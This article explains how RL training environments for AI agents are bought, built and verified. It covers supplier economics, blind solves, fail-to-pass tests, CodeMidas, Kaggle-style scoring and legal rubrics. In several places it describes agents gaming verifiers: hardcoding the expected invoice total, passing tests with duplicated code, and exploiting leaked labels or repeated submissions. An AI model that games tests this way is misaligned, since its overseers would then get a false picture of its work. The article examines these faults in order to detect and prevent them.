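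A replica of an application can serve many tasks, so its cost per task falls as suppliers write more of them. A $300,000 replica adds $1,000 to the cost of each task if it is used for 300 tasks, but only $100 if it is used for 3,000. This gives suppliers a reason to write many tasks for one application, even if the agent learns less from the later ones.

Two founders independently said that an exclusive sale costs four to five times as much as a non-exclusive one. A task that sells to several labs for $1,000 each would cost one lab $4,000 to $5,000 to buy exclusively. The premium seems to compensate the seller for lost sales, since only a handful of leading labs buy at scale.

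The price of a task is only part of what a lab spends on it. Mechanize, an environment startup, estimates that training uses about $2,400 of computing power per task. If that is right, a faulty $200 task wastes twelve times its price in computing. Mechanize has an interest in this argument because the argument favours expensive tasks, but a faulty task would still waste computing power if the true figure were lower.

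One founder had seen labs do substantially more of the work in-house. Doing so saves them the supplier's margin and keeps their training priorities confidential, and in some fields, such as AI research, their own staff are the experts. Kourabi and Patel report that OpenAI is building an internal team for human data. They believe Anthropic, by contrast, buys from more than a dozen environment companies and requires most of them to use a common technical format, which makes suppliers easier to replace.

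The interviewees saw quality control as the main obstacle to growth. Finding experts was easier than managing them, and one researcher at a newer lab asked how to make sure that contractors weren't using language models. Suppliers also know little about how customers use the environments after delivery. When Barber and Denain asked one founder whether customers used them for reinforcement learning or to produce examples for fine-tuning, the founder found it hard to say.

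These interviews are a small, anonymous sample, and several interviewees profit if buyers believe that good tasks are scarce. The usual price range is better supported than most of the findings, because a researcher at a newer lab gave the same range as the founders.

### Mercor and Halluminate

The sellers have since published larger numbers. In a 2026 talk, published as Sequoia Capital's *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat*, Foody said experts worked 2.5 million hours through Mercor in the second quarter. He said tasks cost between $50 and $10,000, and some leading labs might buy 50,000 a month. For example, a task that takes an expert ten hours at $150 an hour costs Mercor $1,500 before its margin.

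These are Mercor's own figures, but they can be checked for consistency. At $2,000 each, a price Foody used as an example, 50,000 tasks a month would bring in $1.2 billion a year from one lab. The host of the talk put Mercor's total revenue at a rate of about $2 billion a year. So either very few labs buy on this scale or most tasks cost much less than $2,000. The figures for expert hours support the same conclusion. If one lab bought 150,000 tasks in a quarter, Mercor's experts could spend under 17 hours on each task, even if they worked for nobody else.

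Mercor depends on these customers, as *Mercor's Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* (Weinberg and Hornstein) found from financial documents rather than the company's statements. In *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (Foody, 2026), Mercor announced $750 million in new funding at a $20 billion valuation and a network of more than five million experts. The network's size is a poor guide to how many people write tasks. Earlier in the year, Mercor told Dzieza that about 30,000 professionals worked on its platform each week.

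In July 2026 Mercor bought Deeptune, whose team had spent two years recreating hundreds of business applications. Foody had invested in Deeptune before the purchase (Dina, 2026, *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune*). Mercor can now supply the software, documents, tasks and verifiers, which would otherwise come from several companies.

Halluminate is far smaller, with nine employees. Its chief executive, Jerry Wu, told Shao that four of the top five US labs with closed models are paying customers, that the company is profitable and that its revenue has passed the "mid-eight figures" a year, or roughly $50 million. No outside accounts support these claims. Wu also estimates that Halluminate's environments have to double in complexity every six to eight months to keep challenging the best models. If so, a set of tasks loses much of its value within a year, and suppliers have to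 keep hiring experts to write new ones.

Wu reports that Halluminate's investors include individual researchers at Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. *Bespoke Labs raises $40M to train reliable AI agents* (Dina, 2026) reports investors from the same three companies at another environment startup. An employee who owns part of a supplier gains when their lab buys from it, and may work close to the people who judge the supplier's tasks. This is a potential conflict of interest, though there is no sign in either case that it influenced a purchase.

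### How people check a task

Suppliers and labs often want tasks that current models fail, which makes quality control harder. Suppose 10% of newly written tasks are faulty, and a model fails all of these along with 20% of the sound ones. Out of 1,000 tasks, it fails 100 faulty ones and 180 sound ones. If the supplier keeps only the tasks the model failed, the share of faulty tasks rises from 10% to 36%.

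One way to find flaws in a task is a blind solve, in which a second expert gets the same instruction and files as the agent, but not the reference solution. If the expert succeeds, the task is possible. If they reach a different but defensible answer, the instruction is ambiguous or the criteria are too narrow. A blind solve would also catch the missing file path in Anthropic's example, because a person who has never seen the path can't guess it either. But blind solves are expensive, since the second expert may need as much time as the first, and they can miss a mistaken assumption shared by two experts with the same training.

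A blind solve tests only one route through the task. To see how the verifier handles others, Mercor runs the model it wants to improve ten times and scores every rollout. Human reviewers and software agents then check whether the scores match what the task was meant to reward. If a scoring error shows up in a share q of rollouts, the chance of seeing it at least once in ten is

1 − (1 − q)¹⁰.

A reviewer who reads ten randomly chosen rollouts has only a 40% chance of seeing an error that affects 5% of rollouts, compared with 89% for an error that affects 20%. If the reviewer misses a rare error, training can make it common, because an agent that earns reward from it will repeat it.

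Mercor also aims for its rubrics to rank rollouts as human experts would. The order matters because GRPO compares the rollouts in a group. Suppose a lawyer prefers memo A to memo B because only A mentions that a limit on liability is missing, but the rubric gives A 70 points and B 80. Training then pushes the model towards B. If the rubric instead scored every memo ten points too low, the model would learn the same thing as it would from the correct scores, since GRPO subtracts the group's average.

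One simple way to measure agreement is to count the pairs of rollouts that the rubric and the lawyer rank in the same order. Ten rollouts form 45 pairs, so if the rubric and the lawyer differ on nine pairs, they agree on 80%. Foody does not say how much agreement Mercor requires. Even a perfect match with one lawyer would not prove the rubric correct, because another lawyer might rank the memos differently.

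As a final check, the buyer can run an ablation, which means training one model with a supplier's data and another without it, then comparing the two. Huxiu's *大模型数据的隐秘江湖* (2026), an article on China's data market, reports that labs there test suppliers one by one in this way and permanently exclude those whose data don't help. Inspecting only part of the data can miss poor work. In one order worth 5 million yuan, the first 5% of the data was carefully made and the rest was padding, so a buyer who inspected only the first items would have found nothing wrong. The order had passed through so many subcontractors that the people at the end earned 1.5 to 3 yuan per item.

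Ablations show whether a supplier's data raised a score, but not which tasks were faulty or whether the score is a good measure of ability. Huxiu also describes suppliers that create a benchmark and then sell training data from the same source. A lab that tested those data on that benchmark would see a higher score even if the model had become no better at the work.

### The people who write the criteria

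Pay varies widely. In October 2026, PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* reported advertised rates of $400 an hour for civil rights attorneys. Slashdot's *A New White-Collar Gig Economy*, summarising Bloomberg's reporting, gives a range of $20 to $185 for contract work at Mercor and up to $1,000 at its competitor Surge AI. Advertised rates don't show how many hours people get or whether they last. Nearly every worker Dzieza interviewed said that as projects went on, pay fell, demands grew and the time allowed for each task shrank.

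Some of these workers create whole simulated companies. Mercor forms teams of bankers, consultants or lawyers to play the staff of an invented firm and write a hundred or more documents, such as slide decks and forecasts for a mining company considering a move into data centres. Another team looks for tasks in this setting that a model fails, then writes the rubrics and reference answers. This second team has to work from the documents alone, without the first team's knowledge of why they were written as they were.

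Time pressure can lead experts to write tasks with chatbots, while the labs paying for the tasks believe they are getting the experts' own judgement. Mercor tracks contractors' activity with monitoring software, partly to stop them from using AI. One retail expert's time limit for writing a task that a model would fail was cut from eight hours to five, then to three and a half. She turned off the monitoring, asked two chatbots how to write a task they couldn't answer, and used another to make the result sound human.

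Dzieza's interviewees may be unhappier than the average contractor, and Mercor said many of the complaints came from people who expected a full-time job. But the retail expert's account shows a fault that a reviewer would struggle to see in the finished task.

### Secret criteria

The people who write criteria, those who train agents on them and those who later rely on the agents usually don't know one another. Mercor's contractors know a project by its code name and the lab only as "the client". If they find out which lab it is, they aren't allowed to tell even their colleagues. A senior employee at another large data company told Dzieza that the labs also withhold information from suppliers, so suppliers can't tell workers what is coming.

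Labs have understandable reasons for not publishing their tasks and criteria. A list of the tasks they buy would show competitors what their models do badly. Kourabi and Patel report that after Meta invested in the data company Scale AI, several other labs mostly stopped buying from it because they did not want Meta to see which data they sought. Criteria also become less useful as a test if models can read them online before attempting the task.

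When labs keep a rubric's purpose and results secret, the experts who write it can't correct their misunderstandings. A lawyer who thinks that a rubric is for a one-off evaluation may leave out things that any sensible memo would include. These omissions matter more in training, because the agent gains nothing from work that no criterion covers. If the lawyer never learns what the rubric is for, or how agents scored on it, the lawyer's next rubric may have the same gaps. The lab's engineers can see the scores but may not know enough law to notice what is missing.

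The consequences reach people who have no contact with the lab, the supplier or the lawyer who wrote the rubric. Suppose the rubric for the contract task checks every requested change, but not whether the agent warns the client that one of them is risky. An agent trained on many such rubrics could learn to make the changes neatly without warning anyone. A law firm that used the agent could test it on old contracts, but would have to think of testing for warnings. If a client then lost money, nobody outside the lab could find out whether the training had ever rewarded a warning. The lawyer could not discuss the rubric, and the supplier might not know whether the lab had trained on it.

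Independent testing would help, but the same company may provide both the training and the test. Foody writes that Mercor serves labs and ordinary businesses with the same experts, evaluation methods and training infrastructure, and presents this as an advantage. This lets Mercor learn from businesses which tasks matter. But if Mercor's experts tend to overlook warnings, a business could train or choose an agent with that fault and then pay Mercor for an evaluation that misses it.

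When a vendor sells the same dataset to several labs, their models can share its faults. Mercor says it has spent hundreds of millions of dollars on ready-made datasets that it sells to more than one customer. A business comparing agents from two labs may therefore be comparing models trained on the same rubrics. Some of this trade crosses borders. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* cites a Forbes estimate that the six largest Chinese labs spend about $500 million a year with American data-labelling companies, though only an unknown part of that goes to environments.

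Labs and suppliers could reveal more without giving away the answers. They could publish sample tasks, as Mercor does with some of its legal work, and state who wrote the criteria and how often experts agreed with the scores. Large companies can also have their own staff write criteria for the agents they use, which brings the people who set the standard much closer to those who depend on it. Mercor now sells a service for this. But a small law firm that subscribes to a general-purpose agent has to accept the criteria without being able to read them or find out who wrote them.

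## Checking work by running it: software and data science

An execution check is a verifier that runs the work to test whether it does what it should. It may call a function with chosen inputs, score a file of predictions against the true values, or compare a computed figure with the right one. Code and data analysis can often be checked this way, whereas a rubric for a legal memo depends on what its author thinks a good memo contains.

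An execution check must fail on the starting state and pass on the reference solution before anyone trains on it. If it passes on the starting state, the agent earns reward for doing nothing. If it fails on the reference solution, the task may be impossible. *SETA* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) calls these conditions the no-op test and the oracle test. Its no-op test is especially strict, requiring all of a task's tests to fail before the agent acts, because *SETA* rewards partial success. The reward is the fraction of tests passed, plus 0.2 if all of them pass, so a test that passed at the start would give every rollout unearned reward.

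The two conditions cover only two of the many states in which an attempt can end. Suppose the task is to export customer records to customers.csv, and the test only checks that a file with that name exists. The test fails at the start, when the file is missing, and passes on the reference solution, which creates it. Both conditions hold, but the test would also accept an empty file.

### One bug fix, two kinds of test

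The verifier for the invoice library runs two kinds of test. Fail-to-pass tests fail on the original code and pass on the reference solution, so they check whether the code has been repaired. Pass-to-pass tests pass on both versions, so they check whether the change broke anything that already worked.

Suppose an invoice has three lines of $1.04, each with a 10% discount, so each line comes to $0.936. The faulty code rounds each line to $0.94 before adding them, which gives $2.82. The exact sum is $2.808, so the total should be $2.81. The invoice also prints each line separately, and there $0.94 is correct.

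| Version of the code | Total (fail-to-pass test expects 2.81) | Printed line (pass-to-pass test expects 0.94) | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.82, fails | 0.94, passes | Rejected |
| Reference solution: adds exact amounts, then rounds | 2.81, passes | 0.94, passes | Accepted |
| Agent A: stops rounding the lines, rounds only the total | 2.81, passes | 0.936, fails | Rejected |
| Agent B: returns 2.81 for this one invoice | 2.81, passes | 0.94, passes | Accepted |

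Agent A makes a natural mistake that only the pass-to-pass test catches. Agent B takes the shortcut described earlier, which works if the agent knows the test invoice, perhaps because the bug report quotes it. A second fail-to-pass test with different prices, hidden from the agent, would catch the shortcut.

### Turning past changes into tasks

A pull request is a proposed change to a repository that other developers review before merging it. Many pull requests fix a bug and add tests for the fix, so they already contain most of a training task. Two Chinese developers describe in detail how to turn pull requests into training tasks: Alibaba's Qwen team in the *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) and the KwaiKAT team in the *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026).

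The first step is to split the pull request into three parts. The repository just before the change becomes the starting state, the code change becomes the reference solution, and the new tests become part of the verifier.

Next, an agent has to get the old project running, so it writes a script that installs the software the project depends on and runs its tests. At first, KwaiKAT's system built a working environment this way in only 16.5% of cases. Templates for common programming languages and a library of earlier successes raised that to 57.2%, and the team ended up with over 100,000 environments in 12 languages. A script can also report success without having run the intended tests, so a second agent reads the detailed test results. It accepts the environment only if more than 90% of the expected tests appear and their outcomes stay the same from run to run.

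The third step is to write the instruction. The original bug report may be vague or may not match what the developers finally changed. KwaiKAT has a model write a new description, taking the problem mainly from the code change, the required behaviour mainly from the tests, and the names and interfaces from both. Xiaomi's team keeps the original report if it is complete enough. Otherwise, according to *MiMo-V2.6*, a model writes a replacement and leaves out details that could reveal the solution. A description that follows the tests closely is fairer to the agent but can give away more of the answer.

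The builder then runs the tests on the code before and after the change and sorts them into fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass tests. If no test goes from failing to passing, the verifier can't detect the repair, so the task is useless. The builder also deletes later versions of the code so that an agent can't copy the published fix.

The last step is filtering. Badertdinov, Nekrashevich and colleagues (2026) use a panel of model judges to discard unsound tasks from their collection, SWE-rebench V2. *SWE-Universe* (2026) first tests the tasks on the model to be trained and drops those that are too easy or too hard for it. Reinforcement learning on the rest raised the score of the small model Qwen3-30B-A3B from about 32% to a peak of 42.0% on SWE-bench Multilingual, a set of real bug reports in several programming languages.

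This method needs pull requests that come with good tests. *SWE-smith* instead damages working code until existing tests fail, and produced 50,000 tasks from 128 repositories. The Qwen team used a similar method to make about 800,000 tasks, keeping an inserted bug only if it made existing tests fail and removing it made them pass again. But the repository still needs tests, and bugs that a model generates may differ from those that people make.

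### CodeMidas, which needs only source code

*CodeMidas* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026), from Xiaomi and three universities, treats any working feature as the solution to the task of writing that feature. It needs no pull requests, bug reports, documentation or existing tests.

An agent first searches a codebase for a feature that users can call and whose effects they can observe, such as a command-line option or a library function. It removes the feature's core code, which becomes the reference solution, and adjusts the rest so that the project remains a sensible starting point. It then writes an instruction that gives the inputs, the required behaviour and the public interfaces.

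Next, an agent runs the original code on a range of inputs and records the results as the expected answers, so nobody has to work them out by hand. But the original code does many things that the instruction doesn't mention, such as listing results in a particular order. An agent therefore reviews every comparison in the tests and loosens any that the instruction doesn't support. For example, if the instruction requires a certain type of error, the test checks the type and ignores the wording of the message. If the original code has a bug that the instruction doesn't rule out, solutions may still have to reproduce the bug to pass the tests.

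The pipeline then runs each task in six fresh containers. The tests must fail in the two containers with the starting code and pass in the four with the reference solution.

Finally, agents attempt the tasks. One looks for leftovers that would let it recover the solution without doing the work. Another tries each task four times, and a reviewing agent checks whether the verifier judged the attempts correctly. A frontier model also attempts each task several times, and Ye and colleagues keep only the tasks it solves on some attempts but not all. This left 5,545 tasks from 3,185 codebases in 23 programming languages. The median reference solution adds or deletes 142 lines, and about two-thirds of the solutions change at least two source files.

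Ye and colleagues trained Xiaomi's model MiMo-V2.5 on these tasks with GRPO, using 32 rollouts per task and a pass-or-fail reward. The model's scores rose on all five outside benchmarks and on 200 CodeMidas tasks they had kept out of training.

| Test | Kind of work | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE | Changes to existing repositories | 10.0% | 21.7% |
| ProgramBench | Building whole programs (share passing at least 95% of tests) | 4.5% | 21.5% |
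| Terminal-Bench v2.1 | Command-line work | 63.7% | 72.2% |
| Held-out CodeMidas tasks | Writing missing features | 35.0% | 44.7% |

By the end of training, the agent made 40 searches and file reads before its first edit, up from 27, and ran slightly more kinds of checks on its own code afterwards.

Ye and colleagues also tested whether the filtering was worthwhile by training the same model on about 8,000 tasks that had not gone through the cleaning, the container runs or the agents' attempts. The model scored 17.1% on DeepSWE, compared with 21.7% when trained on the 5,545 filtered tasks and 17.6% when trained on only 1,000 of them. On SWE-bench Pro, another set of repository tasks, training on the full filtered set raised the score by only 0.6 points over the unfiltered set, so the size of the benefit depends on the test. The filters remove both tasks with faulty tests and tasks that are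 wasted because every rollout gets the same reward, so the experiment can't show how much of the benefit comes from removing each kind.

### How Xiaomi audits its coding tasks

CodeMidas supplies one of five kinds of coding task for MiMo-V2.6, the next model in the series. The others come from pull requests, real requests by Xiaomi employees, detailed specifications, and agents that expand a task into a longer project. Xiaomi's engineers also use public and purchased tasks. Because the tasks come from so many sources, the engineers need a check that works on any of them.

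A coding agent first attempts each task four times. An auditing agent then gets the instruction, the tests, the reference solution and, for each attempt, the submitted code, the test results and the full log. It writes down what a correct solution has to do and considers whether the tests cover that, before judging the four submissions and comparing its judgements with the rewards. If it finds a passing submission wrong, it flags a possible false positive, which suggests that the tests miss something. If it finds a failing submission correct, it flags a possible false negative, which suggests that the tests are too strict or that something went wrong when they ran.

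With four rollouts, the audit has only about a 19% chance of encountering an error that affects 5% of rollouts, compared with 40% for Mercor's ten. The auditor is a language model reading code, so it can also be wrong. Comparing its judgments with the test results is still useful, because tests and readers tend to make different mistakes.

The engineers separately check for unstable tests, which pass or fail at random on the same code, for instance because they depend on timing. For tasks with a reference solution, they require the fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass results to stay the same across eight reruns. If a test wrongly rejects correct code 20% of the time, eight runs on the reference solution have an 83% chance of exposing it. If it does so 5% of the time, the chance is 34%.

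Such a test could do serious damage in training. Suppose all 16 rollouts on a task are correct and the verifier wrongly rejects 5% of correct work. It will reject at least one rollout in 56% of such groups. If it rejects exactly one, standard GRPO gives that rollout an advantage of −3.87, although it was as good as the others. The form that Xiaomi uses on coding tasks doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so the advantage is only −0.94.

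### Scoring predictions on hidden data

Data science tasks often have no single correct result. For example, many programs could predict which of a company's customers will cancel, some better than others. The agent is usually given one set of customers whose outcomes are known and a second set whose outcomes are hidden. It predicts the outcomes for the second set, and the verifier scores those predictions against the hidden outcomes, or labels.

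Kaggle, a website that hosts prediction contests, has years of such tasks. Qiang, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *MLE-Dojo*, turned more than 200 past competitions into environments, 150 of them for training. Competitions use different measures of accuracy, so the reward is based on how the agent would have ranked among the people who entered:

s = 1 − p/N,

where p is the agent's rank and N the number of entries. Rank 200 out of 1,000 earns 0.8. The human results show which scores are achievable, much as a reference solution does. But the comparison is approximate. Kaggle may not publish the labels of its official test data, so a task builder has to hold back part of the labelled data instead, and the agent's score then comes from different cases than the human scores.

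Training on such tasks is slow because each attempt may involve training a prediction model. *ML-Agent* (2025) trained on only nine tasks and tested on ten others. *AceGRPO* (2026) trained on 134 competitions from MLE-Dojo, leaving out those that also appear in MLE-bench, the standard benchmark for this work. It needed 80 graphics processors just to run the agents' experiments.

One way to make runs faster is to shrink the data. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, report that an average run of the agent's code takes nearly 200 seconds on standard tasks. They had a group of agents invent tasks with only 50–200 data points each, and a run on these takes under 15 seconds. In one task, the agent has to grade road damage from images, and a hidden rule sets the true grade from the share of edge pixels, with some added blur.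 The agents that invent the tasks also run several simple prediction methods on each one, and the resulting scores become milestones for the reward.

Zhou and colleagues, at Meta, trained three small models this way. On MLE-bench-lite, a subset of 22 real competitions, the models won 20% to 67% more medals than versions trained by supervised fine-tuning. These gains are relative, and with only 22 competitions, a single medal changes the medal rate by 4.5 percentage points. Still, the improvement on real data suggests that the agents learned more than how to guess invented rules. They can't learn everything from tiny datasets, though, because some methods work well only with many thousands of examples.

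*MLExpert* (Du, Shi and colleagues, 2026) keeps real competitions as tasks and changes the training procedure. Each run lasts up to 12 hours on one graphics processor, so a GRPO group of eight runs could take 96 processor-hours before the model learned anything. *MLExpert* therefore gives a reward after each experiment within a run and applies it to all the decisions made since the previous experiment.

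| Result of the experiment | Reward |
|---|---|
| The agent's code crashes | −1.0 |
| No crash, but nothing the verifier can score | −0.6 |
| Valid predictions, no medal | −0.4 |
| Bronze or silver medal | 1.0 |
| Gold medal | 2.0 |

The reward for a valid result also rises by 0.2 if the result beats the previous one and falls by 0.2 if it is worse. Valid predictions that don't win a medal still earn a negative reward, which discourages the agent from stopping at the first program that runs. In *DSGym*, Nie, Wang and colleagues (2026) found this habit in leading models of the time. On a set of hard competitions, the models often submitted valid predictions but won almost no medals.

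After supervised fine-tuning and this form of reinforcement learning, a model with 35 billion parameters won medals in 72.7% of attempts on the 22 competitions, up from 37.9%. In the same harness, the much larger Kimi-K3 also reached 72.7%, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reached 77.3%. The trained model scored 69.7% in Claude Code, a different harness, up from 42.4% before training, so most of the gain didn't depend on the harness Du and colleagues had built.

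### Matching an answer

In other tasks, the agent answers a question that has one computable answer, such as what the average order value was in March. The verifier compares the agent's answer with a stored one and allows for small numerical differences.

The first condition on an execution check is harder to meet here than it looks, because an agent that submits nothing will fail but one that ignores the data and guesses may pass. When Nie and colleagues gave models questions from three benchmarks without the data files, accuracy on one of them, QRData, fell by only about 40%. The models could answer many questions from general knowledge, from the form of the question or perhaps from memory. Nie and colleagues therefore dropped every question that at least three of five models got right without the files. This is a stricter no-op test, because an attempt that never opens the data has to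 fail.

An agent then explored datasets, wrote its own questions and answered them by running code. After filtering, 2,000 examples remained for supervised fine-tuning. A four-billion-parameter model's score on hard financial questions from the DABStep benchmark rose from 2.9% to 33.1%. That is close to Claude Sonnet 4.5's 37.0%, but the training questions were based on examples from DABStep and QRData, so the test was not entirely new to the model.

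*EnvLunch* (2026) describes a way to make such tasks for reinforcement learning without human labels. A program chains together random database operations, such as selecting rows and grouping them, and the agent has to recover the chain. Each task has a known answer because the program generated the chain. That answer may not be useful to anyone, so the paper treats this training as a warm-up.

### Reproducing an existing workflow

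A third method uses scientific software as the source of correct answers. *Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026) starts with 500 workflows, programs that turn settings into results, such as the dimensions of a part into a 3D model. The agent sees example inputs and outputs and must write a program that behaves the same way. The verifier runs both programs on hidden inputs and fails the attempt if any output doesn't match. Categories must match exactly, numbers must fall within a tolerance, and shapes are compared geometrically.

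In one task, the example shows a box 16 mm high, and the hidden test requires one 21 mm high. Of eight models, only GPT-5.6 Sol produced a proper box. The other seven produced flat plates, but their output files were valid 3D files and would have passed a verifier that checked only the format.

Li, Shi and colleagues extend the two conditions. The original workflow must pass, and three simple strategies that replay the example outputs must fail. The workflow must also give the same results every time, and those results must depend on its inputs. Two contributors spent about 336 hours preparing the workflows, or under seven minutes for each of the 3,000 resulting tasks. People who reviewed 200 outputs without seeing the verifier's verdicts agreed with those verdicts in 98% of cases. Most disagreements involved numbers near the edge of a tolerance or equivalent ways of describing the same surface.

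The researchers used these tasks for supervised fine-tuning. Training on a teacher model's successful attempts raised Qwen3.8-27B from 47.9% to 53.6% on Terminal-Bench 2.0. Training on the same teacher's failed attempts gave 46.8%, slightly worse than no training, so the verifier's selection mattered. Nobody yet knows whether the tasks would work as well for reinforcement learning. *D3-Gym* (2026), which presents 565 scientific data tasks, also relies on fine-tuning, on the grounds that the models it trained succeed too rarely to learn much from rewards alone.

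This method checks only whether the agent's program agrees with the software, so if a workflow contains a scientific error, the agent must reproduce the error to pass.

### Tests that demand unstated details

A hidden test can depend on a detail that the instruction leaves out, like the file path in Anthropic's example. For the invoice library, the test might call a new function named round_total, and an agent that fixes the bug but gives the function a different name would fail.

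A reference solution doesn't expose a design flaw in a task when the same agent wrote both the solution and the tests. Shen and colleagues therefore look at tasks that agents fail in every rollout. They use a model to classify each task as hard or badly designed, based on the instruction, the tests and the agents' logs. This method found 94 design flaws, affecting about 2% of tasks.

This audit misses unstated details that an agent can sometimes guess. If a quarter of rollouts use the function name the test requires, the task appears usefully difficult, and GRPO trains the model to prefer that name. The reviews in CodeMidas and at Xiaomi are better suited to this case because they compare each test with the instruction regardless of the pass rate. If other code depends on the name, the instruction should include it; otherwise, the test should stop checking it.

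### Code that passes but nobody would maintain

An agent might fix the invoice totals by copying the discount module, changing one line in the copy and leaving the old version in place. All the tests pass. If the instruction asked only for correct totals, the agent did the task, so the pass is not a false positive. But the next developer to change the discount rules will have to find and edit both copies.

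Execution checks can catch some of this by limiting the size of a change or running a program that looks for duplicated code. But a strict size limit would reject a repair that needs many edits, and much of what makes code maintainable depends on the project's conventions. KwaiKAT's team therefore scores successful rollouts on qualities such as how well they follow those conventions and how small the change is. Before using the rollouts as training examples, the team removes those that rely on shortcuts or gives them less weight. Xiaomi similarly compares the passing solutions within a group during reinforcement learning and rewards the better ones more.

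Both methods bring back the judgement that running the code was meant to avoid. A sensible compromise is to reward only solutions that pass the tests, and to use judgements of quality only to rank them. A mistaken judge could then rank a worse solution above a better one, but only if both pass the tests.

### Good scores from leaked data

In data science, leakage means a prediction model has access to information it would not have in real use. Suppose an agent has to predict which customers will cancel, and the data include the date each account closed. A model that uses this date will look almost perfect when the agent tests it on customers with known outcomes.

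If the closing dates are missing from the hidden data, the model's predictions will be inaccurate and the verifier will correctly give a low reward. Du and colleagues let their agent discard a solution when its own test results appear inflated by leakage or overfitting. But if the dates are in the hidden data too, the score stays high, and the verifier accepts a model that would be useless for current customers, who have no closing dates. Hidden labels can't protect against a fault that affects both parts of the data, so someone has to inspect the columns before the task is used for training.

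The labels can also leak through the reward. In MLE-Dojo, the agent sees its score on the held-back data after each full run, and Qiang and colleagues set no limit on the number of submissions. An agent could submit many slightly different solutions and keep the one that happened to fit that data best. The risk was modest in their experiments because agents had only 15 steps, but it would be greater over thousands of steps. A builder can avoid it by keeping a second set of labels for the final score.

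Old competitions pose a further problem, because a model may have been trained on the winning solutions. Partly for this reason, Nie and colleagues built a harder test mostly from newer competitions. GPT-5.1 won medals in 4.8% of them, compared with 22.7% on MLE-bench-lite. Part of that gap must come from the new test's greater difficulty, so the gap doesn't measure how much the model had memorized.

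### A right number and a wrong conclusion

Suppose a shop asks an agent whether its new checkout page increased sales. The agent finds that 4.0% of visitors who saw the new page bought something, against 3.5% of the others, and concludes that the page works. The numbers are correct, but the shop had shown the page only to returning customers, who buy more often anyway, so the page may not have caused the difference. A verifier that checks only the difference of 0.5 percentage points would accept the analysis.

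The obvious fix is to ask for the conclusion as well, with the options "yes", "no" and "cannot tell", but this can reward lucky guesses. An agent that guesses at random will be right a third of the time, so in a group of eight rollouts there is a 96% chance that at least one is right. GRPO would then reinforce whatever reasoning came before the lucky guess.

Another option is to check how the agent reached its answer. When choosing examples for fine-tuning, Nie and colleagues use a model to judge the whole rollout, including whether the results support the answer. In the shop's case, the judgment would have to account for who saw the page, which may require knowledge of the field. When Nie and colleagues examined failed attempts at biology questions, they attributed 85–96% of the failures to a poor grasp of the subject, such as misreading a biological term or misusing a specialist library.

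*Scaling Scientific Discovery Environments for Turn-Level Agentic RL* (2026) proposes a check that needs less judgement during scoring. Each task has a hidden graph of the evidence a sound analysis would gather. Its nodes are steps such as inspecting the data, fitting a model, checking the fit and testing whether the result is robust, and the agent earns credit for each one it completes. For the checkout page, one node could require a comparison among returning customers only. An agent that skipped it would earn less, even if its percentages were right. But the task's author has to foresee which checks matter, and an agent could run the comparison, ignore the result and still report that the page works.

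## Checking work by rubric: finance and law

A verifier can't test a legal memo by running it, as it can with code. Two good lawyers advising a client on an oil spill may cite different cases, stress different risks and recommend different next steps, and a senior partner might sign either memo. A program can check the arithmetic in a company valuation, but the result also depends on assumptions about growth and risk, on which competent bankers differ. Developers therefore usually score such work with a rubric, a list of separate criteria.

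### Criteria and weights

Each criterion is a statement about the work that is either true or false, such as "the memo names the law that caps the client's liability". Its weight is a number that sets how much it counts. A language model, the model judge, decides whether the work meets each criterion. The score is the weighted share of criteria met:

S = (w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ),

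where wᵢ is the weight of criterion i, and pᵢ is 1 if the work meets it and 0 if not.

*BankerToolBench* (Lau, Dücker and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula to grade 100 tasks for junior investment bankers. A critical criterion weighs 10, a major one 5, a minor one 3 and a nice-to-have 1. The average task has 150 criteria. *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025), a set of 1,100 questions in law and finance, also allows negative weights, down to −10, for faults such as discussing an irrelevant section of the tax code. Without negative weights, an agent could keep adding paragraphs in the hope of meeting another criterion and lose no points if they were irrelevant.

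The wording of a criterion determines how much work the judge has to do. To grade "The memo analyses liability correctly", the judge would have to do the legal analysis itself, whereas "The memo states that the maximum is $40 million" requires only careful reading. Akyürek and colleagues therefore ask that each criterion test one thing, contain all the information needed to grade it, and be clear enough for most readers to agree on the verdict. Independent experts who reviewed the finished rubrics agreed with 93.9% of the criteria, but they voted only on the criteria listed, so the figure doesn't measure how often something important was missing.

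### One company's maximum liability

In the talk that Sequoia Capital published, Mercor's Brendan Foody describes a legal environment built around a data room, the collection of files that lawyers search through in a deal or dispute. Lawyers from firms such as Latham & Watkins write up a matter they once worked on and outline the messages, emails and files it would involve, including file sizes. Models help write the contents, which Mercor loads into copies of Google's office programs. One task is to compare the maximum total liability of a tanker company, Sterling Oil Tankers International, with that of an energy company under an Oil and Petroleum Act.

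Suppose the rubric had the following five criteria, each with the same weight. The criteria and the amounts are invented.

1. The memo cites the section of the Act that caps liability.
2. It identifies Sterling as the owner of the ship.
3. It gives the ship's tonnage, on which the cap depends.
4. It explains when an owner loses the protection of the cap.
5. It states the correct maximum, $40 million.

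A memo that puts the maximum at $14 million but does everything else right meets four of five criteria and scores 0.8, even though a client who relied on it could be $26 million short.

Now suppose that GRPO compares a group of four memos, and the developer can choose among four scoring rules.

| Memo | Equal weights | Figure weighs 10, the others 3 each | Score is zero if the figure is wrong | All five criteria required |
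|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: meets all five | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1 |
| B: meets all but the figure | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0 | 0 |
| C: right figure and two others | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0 |
| D: meets two, wrong figure | 0.40 | 0.27 | 0 | 0 |
| GRPO advantage of memo B | +0.45 | −0.34 | −0.94 | −0.58 |

With equal weights, memo B gets a positive advantage, so training makes its wrong figure more probable. A heavier weight on the figure makes the advantage negative in this group, but B could still get a positive advantage in a group of worse memos. A must-pass criterion prevents this by setting the score to zero when the work fails it.

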